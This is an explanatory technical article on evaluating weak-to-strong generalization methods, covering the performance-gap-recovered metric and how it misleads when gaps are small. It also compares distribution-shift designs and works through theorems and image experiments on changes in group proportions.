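# Evaluating weak-to-strong methods in and out of distribution: what a fair comparison requires

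## Weak-to-strong training and what its evaluations compare

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model trained on a less capable model's labels can become more accurate than the model that supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named and measured this effect at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Other research groups have since proposed training methods that enlarge the effect, and they rank these methods by accuracy on benchmark datasets. The test data often resemble the training data, so a different experiment is needed to find out whether the ranking holds on data unlike the training data.

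### The analogy to human supervision

Developers steer current language models largely by human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably judge whether such code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run, so their feedback would contain many errors. To imitate this situation with existing models, the team used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the system that is more capable than its human reviewers.

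The team named two of the gaps in the analogy. A future system trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably predict human judgements very well, including the mistakes, and could end up reproducing them. Today's large models have had no comparable training in predicting small models' mistakes, so the experiment may make the problem look easier than it is. The second gap is that the large models' pretraining text probably included many of the test tasks in some form.

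*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) points to a further difference. Human experts sometimes have to judge material that is unfamiliar as well as difficult, but the small model in the original experiment never does. For example, a radiologist used to one type of imaging may receive scans from a different machine.

### Three training runs

The experiment starts from pretrained models, which have already learned general patterns from large amounts of data. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a particular task. One experiment consists of three fine-tuning runs:

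1. The weak supervisor. Researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on gold labels, the true answers that come with the dataset.
2. The strong student. The weak supervisor labels examples outside its own training set, and researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model on these weak labels.
3. The strong ceiling. Researchers fine-tune the same large model on gold labels. This run serves as a reference for what the large model can do on the task, and it would be unavailable in the real case, where nobody has the gold labels.

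Burns and colleagues ran this procedure on 22 language classification datasets, on chess puzzles and on the human preference data behind ChatGPT. Their models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They split each language dataset in half, keeping related examples, such as those that share a question, in the same half. They trained the weak supervisor on one half, then used it to label the other half for the student. The weak labels were soft, meaning they were probabilities (such as "70 per cent yes"). For chess, they used 50,000 random puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 to train the student and 5,000 for testing.

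The supervisor has to label examples it wasn't trained on. On its training examples, it would partly reproduce the gold labels it had learned, so the student would receive better supervision than the experiment is meant to provide.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

Training rewards the student for matching the weak labels, including the wrong ones, and with unlimited data a perfect fit would make it a copy of its supervisor, so it is not obvious why it should do better. Burns and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from elicitation, meaning that pretraining has already given the large model a usable representation of the task and the weak labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. Labels that are right most of the time can do this. The student picks up more of the errors when they are easier to learn, and in the team's preliminary experiments, errors that were harder to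 imitate led to better students.

Suppose a weak supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no test questions correctly. The student correctly answers 16 of the 40 questions the supervisor got wrong, but misses 6 of the 60 the supervisor got right, so it answers 70 correctly in total. The two models still agree on 78 questions, and both are wrong on 24 of those.

Students in the OpenAI study copied some of their supervisors' errors and corrected others. Students trained on weak labels with no added technique agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is only possible if they had copied some errors. Yet larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although their greater capacity should make copying easier. On the preference data, where the supervisor was much smaller than the student, test accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student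 had finished one pass through its data.

Theoretical work is consistent with this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that in regression (predicting numerical quantities), under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. For classification, it derives bounds that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and calibration (how well its stated probabilities match actual frequencies), and it warns against training too long on weak labels. The theory depends heavily on its assumptions. In the example above, the student disagrees with its supervisor on 22 questions, and six of those disagreements are new mistakes.

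### Source, fine-tuning and target data

Jeon and colleagues distinguish three sets of data in the experiment. The weak supervisor trains on source data. It then labels fine-tuning data, and the student learns from those labeled examples. Researchers test all the models on target data.

As Jeon and colleagues point out, the original set-up assumes that all three datasets come from a single distribution. The random halves of a language dataset differ only by chance, and the test questions come from the same benchmark. This was a sensible way to begin because it isolates one kind of weakness. The supervisor errs because it is a small model, not because the material is unfamiliar. A radiologist with the wrong scans errs because the material is unfamiliar. To represent this second kind of error, an experiment must draw at least one of the three datasets from a different distribution, and it matters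 which one.

### The performance gap recovered

The usual score in this literature is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. It relates the student's gain over the weak supervisor to the ceiling's gain over the weak supervisor:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on the target data. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered 10 of 20 possible points, so PGR is 50 per cent. PGR is zero if the student matches its supervisor, 100 per cent if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it falls below its supervisor. PGR doesn't show how wide the gap between supervisor and ceiling was, which makes it misleading in some comparisons.

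Even with one method and one distribution, PGR varies widely between tasks. In the OpenAI team's experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks when trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor. On the preference data, students usually recovered about a tenth. In chess, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40 per cent when supervisor and student were closely matched.

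The effect of scale also varied by task, with PGR rising with student size on the language tasks and falling with it in chess. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) varied the quality of an image supervisor by training it for different lengths of time. PGR dropped steadily as the supervisor fell further behind the student's ceiling.

### The competing methods

Naive weak-to-strong training is the baseline for the other methods. It fine-tunes the student on weak labels with ordinary cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model puts less probability on the labelled answer. The OpenAI team added the auxiliary confidence loss and bootstrapping. *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the confidence loss for image models. Other groups increased the number of supervisors, reasoning that different weak models make different mistakes. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong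 from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that several supervisors can represent several people who disagree. Liu and Alahi's co-supervised learning and RAVEN, which Jeon and colleagues designed for shifted data, also use several supervisors.

| Method | Weak supervisors | What the strong student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Naive training | One | The weak labels alone |
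| Auxiliary confidence loss (Burns and colleagues) | One | A blend of the weak label and the student's own current answer |
| Bootstrapping (Burns and colleagues) | One | Labels from a mid-sized model that has itself trained on the weak labels |
| Adaptive confidence loss (Guo and colleagues) | One | The same kind of blend, with proportions set separately for each example |
| Uniform ensemble | Several | The plain average of the supervisors' predictions |
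| Bayesian ensemble (Cui and colleagues) | Several | The supervisors' labels, taken as a small sample from a wider distribution of opinion that the student has to estimate |
| Co-supervised learning (Liu and Alahi) | Several specialists | The label of the specialist closest to the student's latest prediction, after a filter for doubtful labels |
| RAVEN (Jeon and colleagues) | Several | A weighted average whose weights change during training |

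The auxiliary confidence loss deserves a closer look, since most later papers compare themselves with it. For each example the student trains towards the target

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{weak label} + \alpha\cdot \text{student's own hard answer}$$

where "hard" means rounded to a plain yes or no. Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 30 per cent, the student's own answer is "yes", and α is 0.5. The target becomes 65 per cent "yes", so the student's answer overrides the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues raised α from zero to its maximum, 0.5 or 0.75 depending on the size of the student, over the first fifth of training. With their smallest supervisor and largest student, median PGR on the language tasks went from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. With smaller students the method did slightly worse than naive training.

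The training procedure adjusts the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This suits the datasets the team prepared, which have equal numbers of both answers. The paper notes that for unbalanced data, the proportion of "yes" labels should come from the weak supervisor's predictions. Those predictions may be badly off on shifted data, where the supervisor is labelling unfamiliar material.

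The adaptive version raises a difficulty of another sort. Guo and colleagues present their weight β as a way for the student to rely on its own answer or on the supervisor's, according to confidence. Substituting the definition of cross-entropy into their printed formula gives

$$\beta = \frac{p_{\text{weak}}}{p_{\text{own}} + p_{\text{weak}}}$$

where both terms are probabilities that the student assigns, p<sub>own</sub> to its own top answer and p<sub>weak</sub> to the supervisor's answer. A student that puts 90 per cent on its own answer and 10 per cent on the supervisor's would give its own answer a weight of only 0.1. Taken literally, the formula defers to the supervisor most when the student most confidently disagrees, which seems to be the reverse of the intention. Anyone who rebuilds the method should therefore check the released code. Jeon and colleagues avoided the problem by running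 the original implementation.

Bootstrapping helped in chess, where the main problem was large gaps between supervisor and student, but it improved results only slightly on language tasks and not at all on the preference data.

*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) replaces cross-entropy with other measures of the distance between the student's predictions and the weak labels, and reports that two of them, reverse KL and Jeffreys divergence, consistently do better. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model can answer a question unaided, and uses the weak supervisor only for questions the strong model is predicted not to be able to answer.

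### From familiar to unfamiliar data

The ranking of these methods can change with the dataset and the supervisor, even without a distribution shift. Lang and colleagues compared naive training with the auxiliary confidence loss, using GPT-2 as supervisor and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as student, and split each dataset in half as the OpenAI team had done. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the confidence loss scored 82.2 per cent and naive training 77.9. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the confidence loss scored 62.2 per cent, below both naive training at 65.9 and the weak supervisor. When they replaced GPT-2 with a stronger supervisor, the confidence loss did better than naive training on BoolQ too.

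This makes it harder to interpret a reversal that does coincide with a shift. In the image experiments of Jeon and colleagues, for instance, the confidence loss beats bootstrapping on the familiar ImageNet data but trails it on all three benchmarks with a shift. The shift may have caused the reversal, but the three benchmarks are also different tasks from ImageNet, and the SciQ and BoolQ results show that a change of task alone can reverse the ranking.

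A method that beats another on familiar data may or may not beat it on unfamiliar data. There is some reason to expect the advantage to carry over, because every method draws on the same pretrained student, and a better way of eliciting its abilities could help on any data. But the advantage can also depend on conditions that familiar data happen to provide, such as a reasonably accurate supervisor or an even balance of answers.

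## Three places where a distribution shift can enter

Data are "out of distribution" only in comparison with other data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition, that a shift exists when the test data follow a different distribution from the training data. A weak-to-strong experiment trains two models on separate data, so the same test set can be in distribution for the student and out of distribution for its supervisor. Two papers can therefore both report out-of-distribution results from quite different experiments.

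| What shifts | Source data | Fine-tuning data | Target data | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's task | Old kind | New kind | New kind | Experts label material outside their experience |
| The student's test | Old kind | Old kind | New kind | A finished system meets new kinds of request |
| The mix of groups | One mix | Another mix | A third mix | Each dataset over-represents different people or conditions |
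| The difficulty | Usually no supervisor | Easy, with gold labels | Hard | People can check only the easy cases |

### The supervisor labels unfamiliar data

In one design, used in Jeon and colleagues' RAVEN experiments, the fine-tuning data differ from the source data but resemble the target data. Only the supervisor is out of distribution, because the student has already seen many examples of the target inputs, though with unreliable labels. Under the definitions in Yu and colleagues' survey, the student's situation would be closer to domain adaptation, where a model may use data from the test distribution, than to generalization, where the test data are unknown in advance. This set-up is realistic for a hospital that has thousands of unlabelled scans from a new machine and doctors who trained on the old one. A good result is evidence that the method works despite poor labels, but not that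 the student would also perform well on scans from a third machine.

Jeon and colleagues define the shift as the rise in a model's expected loss from the source data to the fine-tuning data. By this definition, there is no shift if the model does as well on the new data as on the old, however different the two datasets look.

### The student meets unfamiliar data

The opposite design draws the source and fine-tuning data from one distribution and the target data from another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply this design to reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. They train the models on one preference dataset and test them on others. A developer is in this position if they can afford human judgements on only a few kinds of request but then release the system to everyone.

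The supervisor labels familiar material, so its labels are as good as they were in the original experiment. This design therefore cannot test how well a student performs when its supervisor labels unfamiliar material.

A low score on the target data can have several causes. The student may have copied errors that matter more on the new data. Fine-tuning on the source data may also have narrowed the student, which could happen with gold labels too. Testing the strong ceiling on the same target data helps separate these two causes, since the ceiling was trained without weak labels. The right answer to the same question may also differ between the datasets. Le and colleagues point out that their preference datasets differ in annotation protocols and preference policies as well as in prompts. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) notes that transfer learning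 researchers often sort problems by how the source and target distributions differ. They call a change in the right answer to the same question posterior drift. No training method can fully overcome posterior drift without some information about the new answers.

### The groups change in proportion

A shift can also change how common each kind of data is while the kinds stay the same. Suppose most training photographs of cows show pastures and most training photographs of camels show deserts. A classifier can then do well by using the background. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label describes. A classifier that relies on it fails on cows in deserts, and how much this lowers its accuracy depends on how many such photographs the test contains.

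*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies weak-to-strong training under this kind of shift. Its motivating examples are medical labels skewed towards certain patients or imaging devices, legal datasets with too many cases from some jurisdictions, and driving data from too narrow a range of weather. In such specialised fields, developers often can neither influence how the data are produced nor collect a balanced replacement.

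Average accuracy can hide what happens to a rare group, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. On a test with four groups of equal size, a supervisor might score 95, 60, 70 and 95 per cent, and its student 98, 58, 78 and 98. Average accuracy would then rise from 80 to 83 per cent, while worst-group accuracy would fall from 60 to 58. According to Yu and colleagues, studies of changed group proportions mainly report the worst group, whereas studies of new domains mainly report the average, so a method that leads in one literature may never have been tested on the other's metric.

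Experiments like these generally can't support claims about new kinds of data, because every group in the test data usually appears in the training data, even if rarely.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Often, people can reliably check easy problems but cannot check hard ones at all. Easy-to-hard experiments imitate this by training a model on easy problems with gold labels and testing it on hard ones. They resemble the design in which the student is tested on unfamiliar data, except that the training labels are correct. Success in these experiments therefore does not show that a method can tolerate wrong labels, and wrong labels are the central difficulty in weak-to-strong training.

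The most detailed recent study found limited transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of every question in six benchmarks from the answers of thousands of language models. They used a model from educational testing in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the gap between a test-taker's ability θ and a question's difficulty β:

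$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

In one study, researchers sorted each benchmark into ten equal bins by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one bin and tested it on the other nine. Models improved most on bins next to the one they had trained on. The improvement shrank as the difficulty gap widened, and at large gaps some models did worse than with no fine-tuning. This happened whether the test bin was harder or easier than the training bin.

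Each bin is small. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 questions in the study, so a bin holds about 130. The models had also already received instruction training. The weak transfer may be partly due to how little the models had to learn.

The study also found that human measures of difficulty matched how hard the problems were for the models poorly and inconsistently, which is a reason to distrust many splits into "easy" and "hard". The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. A split by reasoning steps on MATH would therefore hardly test whether a model can move to problems that are harder for it.

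*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a more favourable result on a narrower kind of difficulty, where harder problems need more steps of the same procedure, such as testing on five-step plans after training on three-step plans. Every training method it compares improved results on the hard cases except plain supervised fine-tuning. This is compatible with the result from Kordi and colleagues, who used only supervised fine-tuning. Their less favourable result is more relevant here because naive weak-to-strong training is also a form of supervised fine-tuning.

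Hard data can differ from easy data in ways other than difficulty. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave their methods easy problems with labels, hard problems without labels, or both. In some tests they added a distracting cue to the hard problems. When the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of a GSM8K problem's two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the grammatical tense of a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

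Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of the unlabelled data. The task was to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones, after training on commands of which 99 or 100 per cent were safe. With a 70-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained only on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No other method exceeded 0.75. The number classifier had an advantage because it never used the skewed data, but it scored only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The team tested no weak-to-strong methods, but they note that such methods rely on confidence losses similar to the techniques they tested, so the same tests are worth running on weak-to-strong methods.

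### Two theorems about group shares

The theory of Liu and colleagues covers changes in group proportions with some precision. Every example belongs to a majority or a minority group, and a photograph is in the minority if its background is unusual for the animal. Three numbers describe the data:

- η<sub>ℓ</sub>, the minority share in the gold-labelled source data that train the supervisor
- η<sub>u</sub>, the minority share in the fine-tuning data that the supervisor labels for the student
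- η<sub>t</sub>, the minority share in the target data

Setting η<sub>t</sub> to 0.5 gives both groups equal weight, and setting it to 1 measures the error on the minority alone.

The theory concerns regression, so the models predict a number. The right answer depends on core features, such as the animal itself, plus random noise. Each model learns only a linear predictor on top of fixed pretrained features. These combine the core features with group features, which reflect how typical the background is. The strong model represents the group information in no more dimensions than the weak one. Both models could express the right answer exactly, so all their errors come from learning with limited, noisy data.

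The first theorem gives the supervisor's expected squared error, beyond the noise that no model could remove, as the datasets and the number of core features grow in fixed proportion:

$$\text{supervisor's error} \to \sigma_y^2\,\gamma_z\left(p_T+\frac{(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\,\lVert\mu_T\rVert^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}\right)$$

The factor in front is the noise in the gold labels, σ<sub>y</sub>², times the number of core features per gold-labelled example, γ<sub>z</sub>. Noisier or scarcer gold labels raise the whole error. Inside the bracket, p<sub>T</sub> is one plus the number of dimensions the supervisor uses for group features, because each extra dimension adds weights to estimate.

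The fraction is the error that the shift adds. It grows with the square of the difference between the test share and the supervisor's training share. It also grows with the separation of the groups, which depends on the distance between their centres in the supervisor's features (μ<sub>T</sub>) and the spread within a group (σ<sub>ξ</sub>). Similarly, a line fitted through scattered points becomes less reliable further from the middle of the data.

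The second theorem gives the student's error:

$$\text{student's error} \to \sigma_y^2\,\gamma_z\left(p_{T\wedge S}+\frac{\lVert(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\,\mu_T+(\eta_t-\eta_u)\,\Xi\mu_S\rVert^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}\right)+\Theta(\nu_z)$$

The matrix Ξ measures how much the two models' group features overlap. The term p<sub>T∧S</sub> ranges from 1, when there is no overlap, to the student's number of dimensions, and it determines how much of the supervisor's random error the student learns. A student that represents backgrounds differently from the supervisor cannot easily reproduce mistakes that depend on the supervisor's representation.

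The numerator of the fraction has two parts. The first is the difference between the two training sets, η<sub>u</sub> − η<sub>ℓ</sub>, multiplied by the group separation in the supervisor's features. The second comes from the difference between the student's training data and the test data, η<sub>t</sub> − η<sub>u</sub>, and matters only to the extent that the two models' features overlap. The last term, Θ(ν<sub>z</sub>), is the error from having a limited number of weak labels, and it becomes negligible when there are many of them.

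If the supervisor's and student's training sets have the same minority share and weak labels are plentiful, the student does at least as well as its supervisor, even on a test set with a different minority share. The student's advantage grows as the overlap between the two models shrinks. If the training sets have different minority shares, the student can do worse than its supervisor, however many weak labels it receives.

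### When the student falls below its supervisor

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the minority share is 0.4 in the supervisor's data, 0.1 in the student's data and 0.5 in the test. The two models' group features do not overlap at all, so Ξ is zero and p<sub>T∧S</sub> is 1. Write r for the group separation ‖μ<sub>T</sub>‖²/σ<sub>ξ</sub>², and leave out the common factor σ<sub>y</sub>²γ<sub>z</sub>. With plentiful weak labels the errors are

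$$\text{supervisor: } p_T+(0.5-0.4)^2r=p_T+0.01r$$

$$\text{student: } 1+(0.1-0.4)^2r=1+0.09r$$

The student is worse when 1 + 0.09r exceeds p<sub>T</sub> + 0.01r, which means

$$r>12.5\,(p_T-1)$$

A shortage of weak labels would only increase the student's error. For a supervisor with a single group dimension, p<sub>T</sub> is 2 and the threshold is 12.5. The student then falls behind only if the groups are clearly distinct in the supervisor's features, with centres more than about 3.5 within-group standard deviations apart (the square root of 12.5).

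Each shift design corresponds to a choice of the three shares, so we can also use the formulas to compare the designs. The table is calculated from the theorems and is not a result in the paper. It assumes p<sub>T</sub> = 2, r = 20, no overlap, plentiful weak labels and a balanced test.

| Supervisor's share | Student's share | What shifts | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Reduction in error |
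|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | The student's test | 6.05 | 1.00 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | The supervisor's task | 6.05 | 5.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | The student's training data only | 2.00 | 5.05 | −3.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | All three differ | 2.20 | 2.80 | −0.60 |

The second and third rows have the same biased supervisor and the same balanced test, and differ only in the data that the supervisor labelled. The student removes most of the supervisor's error in one row and a sixth of it in the other. A paper that described the setup only as "biased supervisor, out-of-distribution test" would leave out which data the supervisor labelled, which accounts for the difference.

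### Why balanced data can lower the gain

Balancing the student's data when the supervisor has learned from skewed data raises the student's error from 1.00 to 5.05 in the table. The student learns from the supervisor's labels, which are least reliable on the minority because the supervisor rarely saw it. Adding minority examples to the fine-tuning data therefore adds more of the labels most likely to be wrong. With gold labels, the same step would add correct information about the minority.

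The size of the effect in the table depends on the assumption that the models' group features do not overlap. When they do, the student's unfamiliarity with the minority group also affects the result, and the best minority share for the student's data can differ from the supervisor's. Liu and colleagues confirmed both patterns on simulated data.

Balancing also has a benefit that the gain does not register. In an appendix, the team derives the difference between the student's errors on the two groups. If the models' group features do not overlap, balanced fine-tuning data remove this difference even when the supervisor is biased. Both groups then have the same error, although it may be a larger one. (With very many weak labels and no overlap, the difference disappears at any share.)

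In the theory, the supervisor does poorly on the minority group only because it has too little data. With enough gold labels, it would become perfect on both groups, however skewed the labels were. Real classifiers may keep relying on the background, so the formulas need to be tested on real images.

### Experiments on four image datasets

Liu and colleagues used three existing datasets and made a fourth, BG-COCO. They divided each into a skewed training pool, a balanced training pool and a balanced test set.

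| Dataset | Usual pairing | Minority share in skewed pool | Skewed pool | Balanced pool | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water, landbirds on land | 0.05 | 4,795 | 7,216 | 1,804 |
| BFFHQ | Young women and old men, in photographs of faces | 0.005 | 19,200 | 3,160 | 792 |
| BG-COCO | Cats indoors, dogs in parks | 0.05 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-9 | Objects on a background from their own class | 0 | 4,050 | 3,240 | 810 |

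Waterbirds, BFFHQ and BG-COCO each have four groups, two common and two rare. The skewed Waterbirds pool, for example, contains 3,498 landbirds on land and only 56 waterbirds on land. In the test sets, the four groups are the same size. Each BFFHQ test group has 198 faces, so one more error in the worst group lowers worst-group accuracy by about half a percentage point.

ImageNet-9 has nine classes and no clear groups, so the team reports only average accuracy for it. Its balanced version gives every object a random background. The team assigns this version a minority share of 0.5 because the background no longer predicts the class. With nine classes, far more than half of random backgrounds would come from the wrong class, so 0.5 is a convention here.

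The experiments used five pretrained image networks: ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE. In each of the ten possible pairs, the model that was less accurate on the dataset supervised the other. The team froze the networks and trained only the final classification layer. This matches the theory, which assumes fixed features, but it leaves open what happens when fine-tuning changes the features. Full fine-tuning could make a student rely more or less on image backgrounds.

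The team then kept the supervisor's data fixed and varied the minority share of the student's data without changing its size. The supervisor and the test stayed the same within each comparison, so any change in raw gain equals the change in the student's accuracy.

| Supervisor's data, and change in the student's data | Score | Waterbirds | BFFHQ | BG-COCO | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
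| Balanced; more minority examples: pairs whose gain rose | Average | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| | Worst group | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | – |
| Skewed; more minority examples: pairs whose gain fell | Average | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| | Worst group | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | – |

Most pairs moved in the direction the theory predicts. Across all rows, average accuracy rose in 36 of 40 cases with a balanced supervisor and fell in 32 of 40 with a skewed one. The drop with a skewed supervisor is more surprising but also less regular, and worst-group accuracy did not fall in 8 of 30 cases. When the supervisor and the student data were equally skewed, the average gain across pairs was positive on all four datasets.

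These counts show only the direction of each change, not its size. The ten pairs also share five networks, so they are not ten independent confirmations. Worst-group accuracy doesn't quite match the theorems, which concern the minority as a whole. Each dataset with defined groups has two minority groups, and the score measures accuracy on only the worse one.

Results from a remedy the team designed also fit the explanation that wrong labels on minority examples cause the damage. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, the team retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the weak label less than ordinary cross-entropy does. When the supervisor's data were skewed and the student's were balanced, these examples came almost entirely from the majority and nearly always had correct weak labels, so selecting them undid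 much of the balancing. Compared with the full remedy, retraining on all examples lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 8.6 percentage points, while keeping the selection but using ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by only 2.4 points.

The remedy also improved on naive training more than the auxiliary confidence loss did on Waterbirds. However, when the supervisor was skewed, the team capped the selection at 60 per cent of the examples to filter for the majority. A developer would have to know which of the two datasets was skewed to make the same choice.

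Liu and colleagues state that they kept only pairs in which the same model stayed stronger as the group shares and sample sizes varied. The table's counts still cover all ten pairs on every dataset, but the comparison of the remedy with naive training covers 35 of the 40 pair-dataset combinations. It omits three pairs on BFFHQ and one each on Waterbirds and ImageNet-9.

The rule keeps "weak" and "strong" meaningful, but it excludes cases where a shift changes which model is better. A developer facing unfamiliar data may not know whether the larger model is still more accurate, and would need gold labels to find out. When two models have similar ability and the mix of groups determines which is more accurate, the comparison doesn't show whether weak-to-strong training would help.

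## How performance gap recovered works and when it misleads

Liu and colleagues measured their students by raw gain over the supervisor, in percentage points. Most weak-to-strong papers instead rank methods by performance gap recovered (PGR), which divides that gain by the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. This makes scores comparable across tasks, but the score can change a great deal when the student's accuracy has hardly changed.

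### What the division corrects for

Raw gain depends on the size of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. In the experiments of Jeon and colleagues, RAVEN raised accuracy by 1.23 points on familiar Amazon reviews with Qwen models, and by 8.96 points on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from unfamiliar camera locations. The gain on iWildCam was about seven times as large, but the ceiling there was 50.93 points above the supervisor, compared with 1.71 points on the reviews. The student therefore recovered about 72 per cent of the gap on the reviews and less than a fifth on iWildCam.

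The unrecovered share matters because weak-to-strong training is supposed to bring out abilities the strong model already has. On shifted Amazon reviews, a supervisor with half a billion parameters trained two Qwen students with RAVEN. The 14-billion-parameter student gained 5.00 points and the 7-billion one 3.81, but the larger student's PGR was only 54 per cent, against 86 for the smaller. The larger student was more accurate, yet almost half of its possible gain was unrecovered.

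PGR also removes the effect of guessing. Random answers score 50 per cent on a yes-or-no test and 25 per cent on a test with four options. The usual correction for guessing subtracts the same constant from all three accuracies and divides the results by the same factor, so it leaves PGR unchanged.

These properties were useful to Burns and colleagues, who had to summarise results across many language tasks and pairs of models. They took two precautions that matter, plotting accuracy alongside PGR and taking the median across the language tasks.

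### A gap close to zero

Write D for the gap between ceiling and supervisor. If the measured accuracies of student, supervisor and ceiling are off by small amounts δ<sub>s</sub>, δ<sub>w</sub> and δ<sub>c</sub>, differentiating the formula for PGR gives the resulting error:

$$\Delta\text{PGR}\approx\frac{\delta_s-(1-\text{PGR})\,\delta_w-\text{PGR}\,\delta_c}{D}$$

PGR divides every error by D, so a one-point error in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 2 percentage points on iWildCam but by 58 on the familiar Amazon reviews.

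The Bayesian ensemble shows what this can do to a bad result. On the familiar reviews its student scored 63.23 per cent, with the supervisor at 67.71 and the ceiling at 69.42:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{63.23-67.71}{69.42-67.71}=\frac{-4.48}{1.71}\approx-262\%$$

On the shifted reviews, the 14-billion-parameter student trained by the same baseline method fell 7.27 points below its supervisor. This was a bigger loss than the other student's, but its PGR was only −78 per cent because the loss was divided by a larger gap, 9.32 points. Ranking the two students by PGR therefore makes the one that lost less accuracy look worse.

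Small gaps inflate good results in the same way. Le and colleagues report a PGR of 661.5 per cent for a Qwen reward model trained with the confidence loss on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The model beat its supervisor by 1.72 points, but the gap between the supervisor's accuracy (71.05 per cent) and the ceiling's (71.31 per cent) was only 0.26 points, or about six pairs in a test set of 2,332. The standard deviations over three random seeds were 0.65 and 0.72 points, both more than twice the gap.

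The same student's PGR would have been 226 per cent if that ceiling had been half a point higher, and −717 per cent if it had been half a point lower.

The gap was even smaller on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons between safer and less safe answers. It was only 0.08 points, about one of the 1,222 test pairs, so gains of 1.23 and 3.36 points became PGRs of 1,537.5 and 4,200 per cent. Le and colleagues report PGR so that their results can be compared with earlier work, but they warn that it can take extreme values when the gap is small, and they print the raw gain next to it. A PGR above 100 per cent also means that the student beat the model trained on gold labels, so the "ceiling" was not an upper limit.

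### When the supervisor matches or beats the ceiling

PGR is undefined when the gap is zero, and its sign is reversed when the gap is negative. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, tested ways of filtering out doubtful weak labels. With Mistral-7B supervising Llama3-8B, the gap was negative on two of their four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference, the supervisor scored 89.4 per cent and the ceiling 89.1. On a set of everyday ethical judgements, they scored 89.4 and 86.5.

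Guo and Yang call PGR invalid in these cases and leave the cells blank. Filling in the HellaSwag cells shows why:

| Student on HellaSwag | Accuracy | Raw gain | PGR if calculated anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 86.6 | −2.8 | 933% |
| Filtered labels | 90.0 | 0.6 | −200% |

The student that lost accuracy gets the high score, and the one that beat its supervisor gets a negative score.

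This can also happen when a supervisor and a ceiling trained on the same source data both meet unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues tested 24 combinations of source dataset, target dataset and model family. In two of them, counting from their accuracy table, the ceiling failed to beat the supervisor. The Qwen supervisor and ceiling trained on PKU-SafeRLHF tied at 81.50 per cent on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. In the other case, the models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the ceiling scored 58.40 per cent and the supervisor 59.43. One student scored 67.63 on that target, above both, and would have a PGR of −796 per cent, while another scored 56.82, below both, and would have a PGR of 253 per cent. Le and colleagues report PGR only for familiar data and use other measures for transfer.

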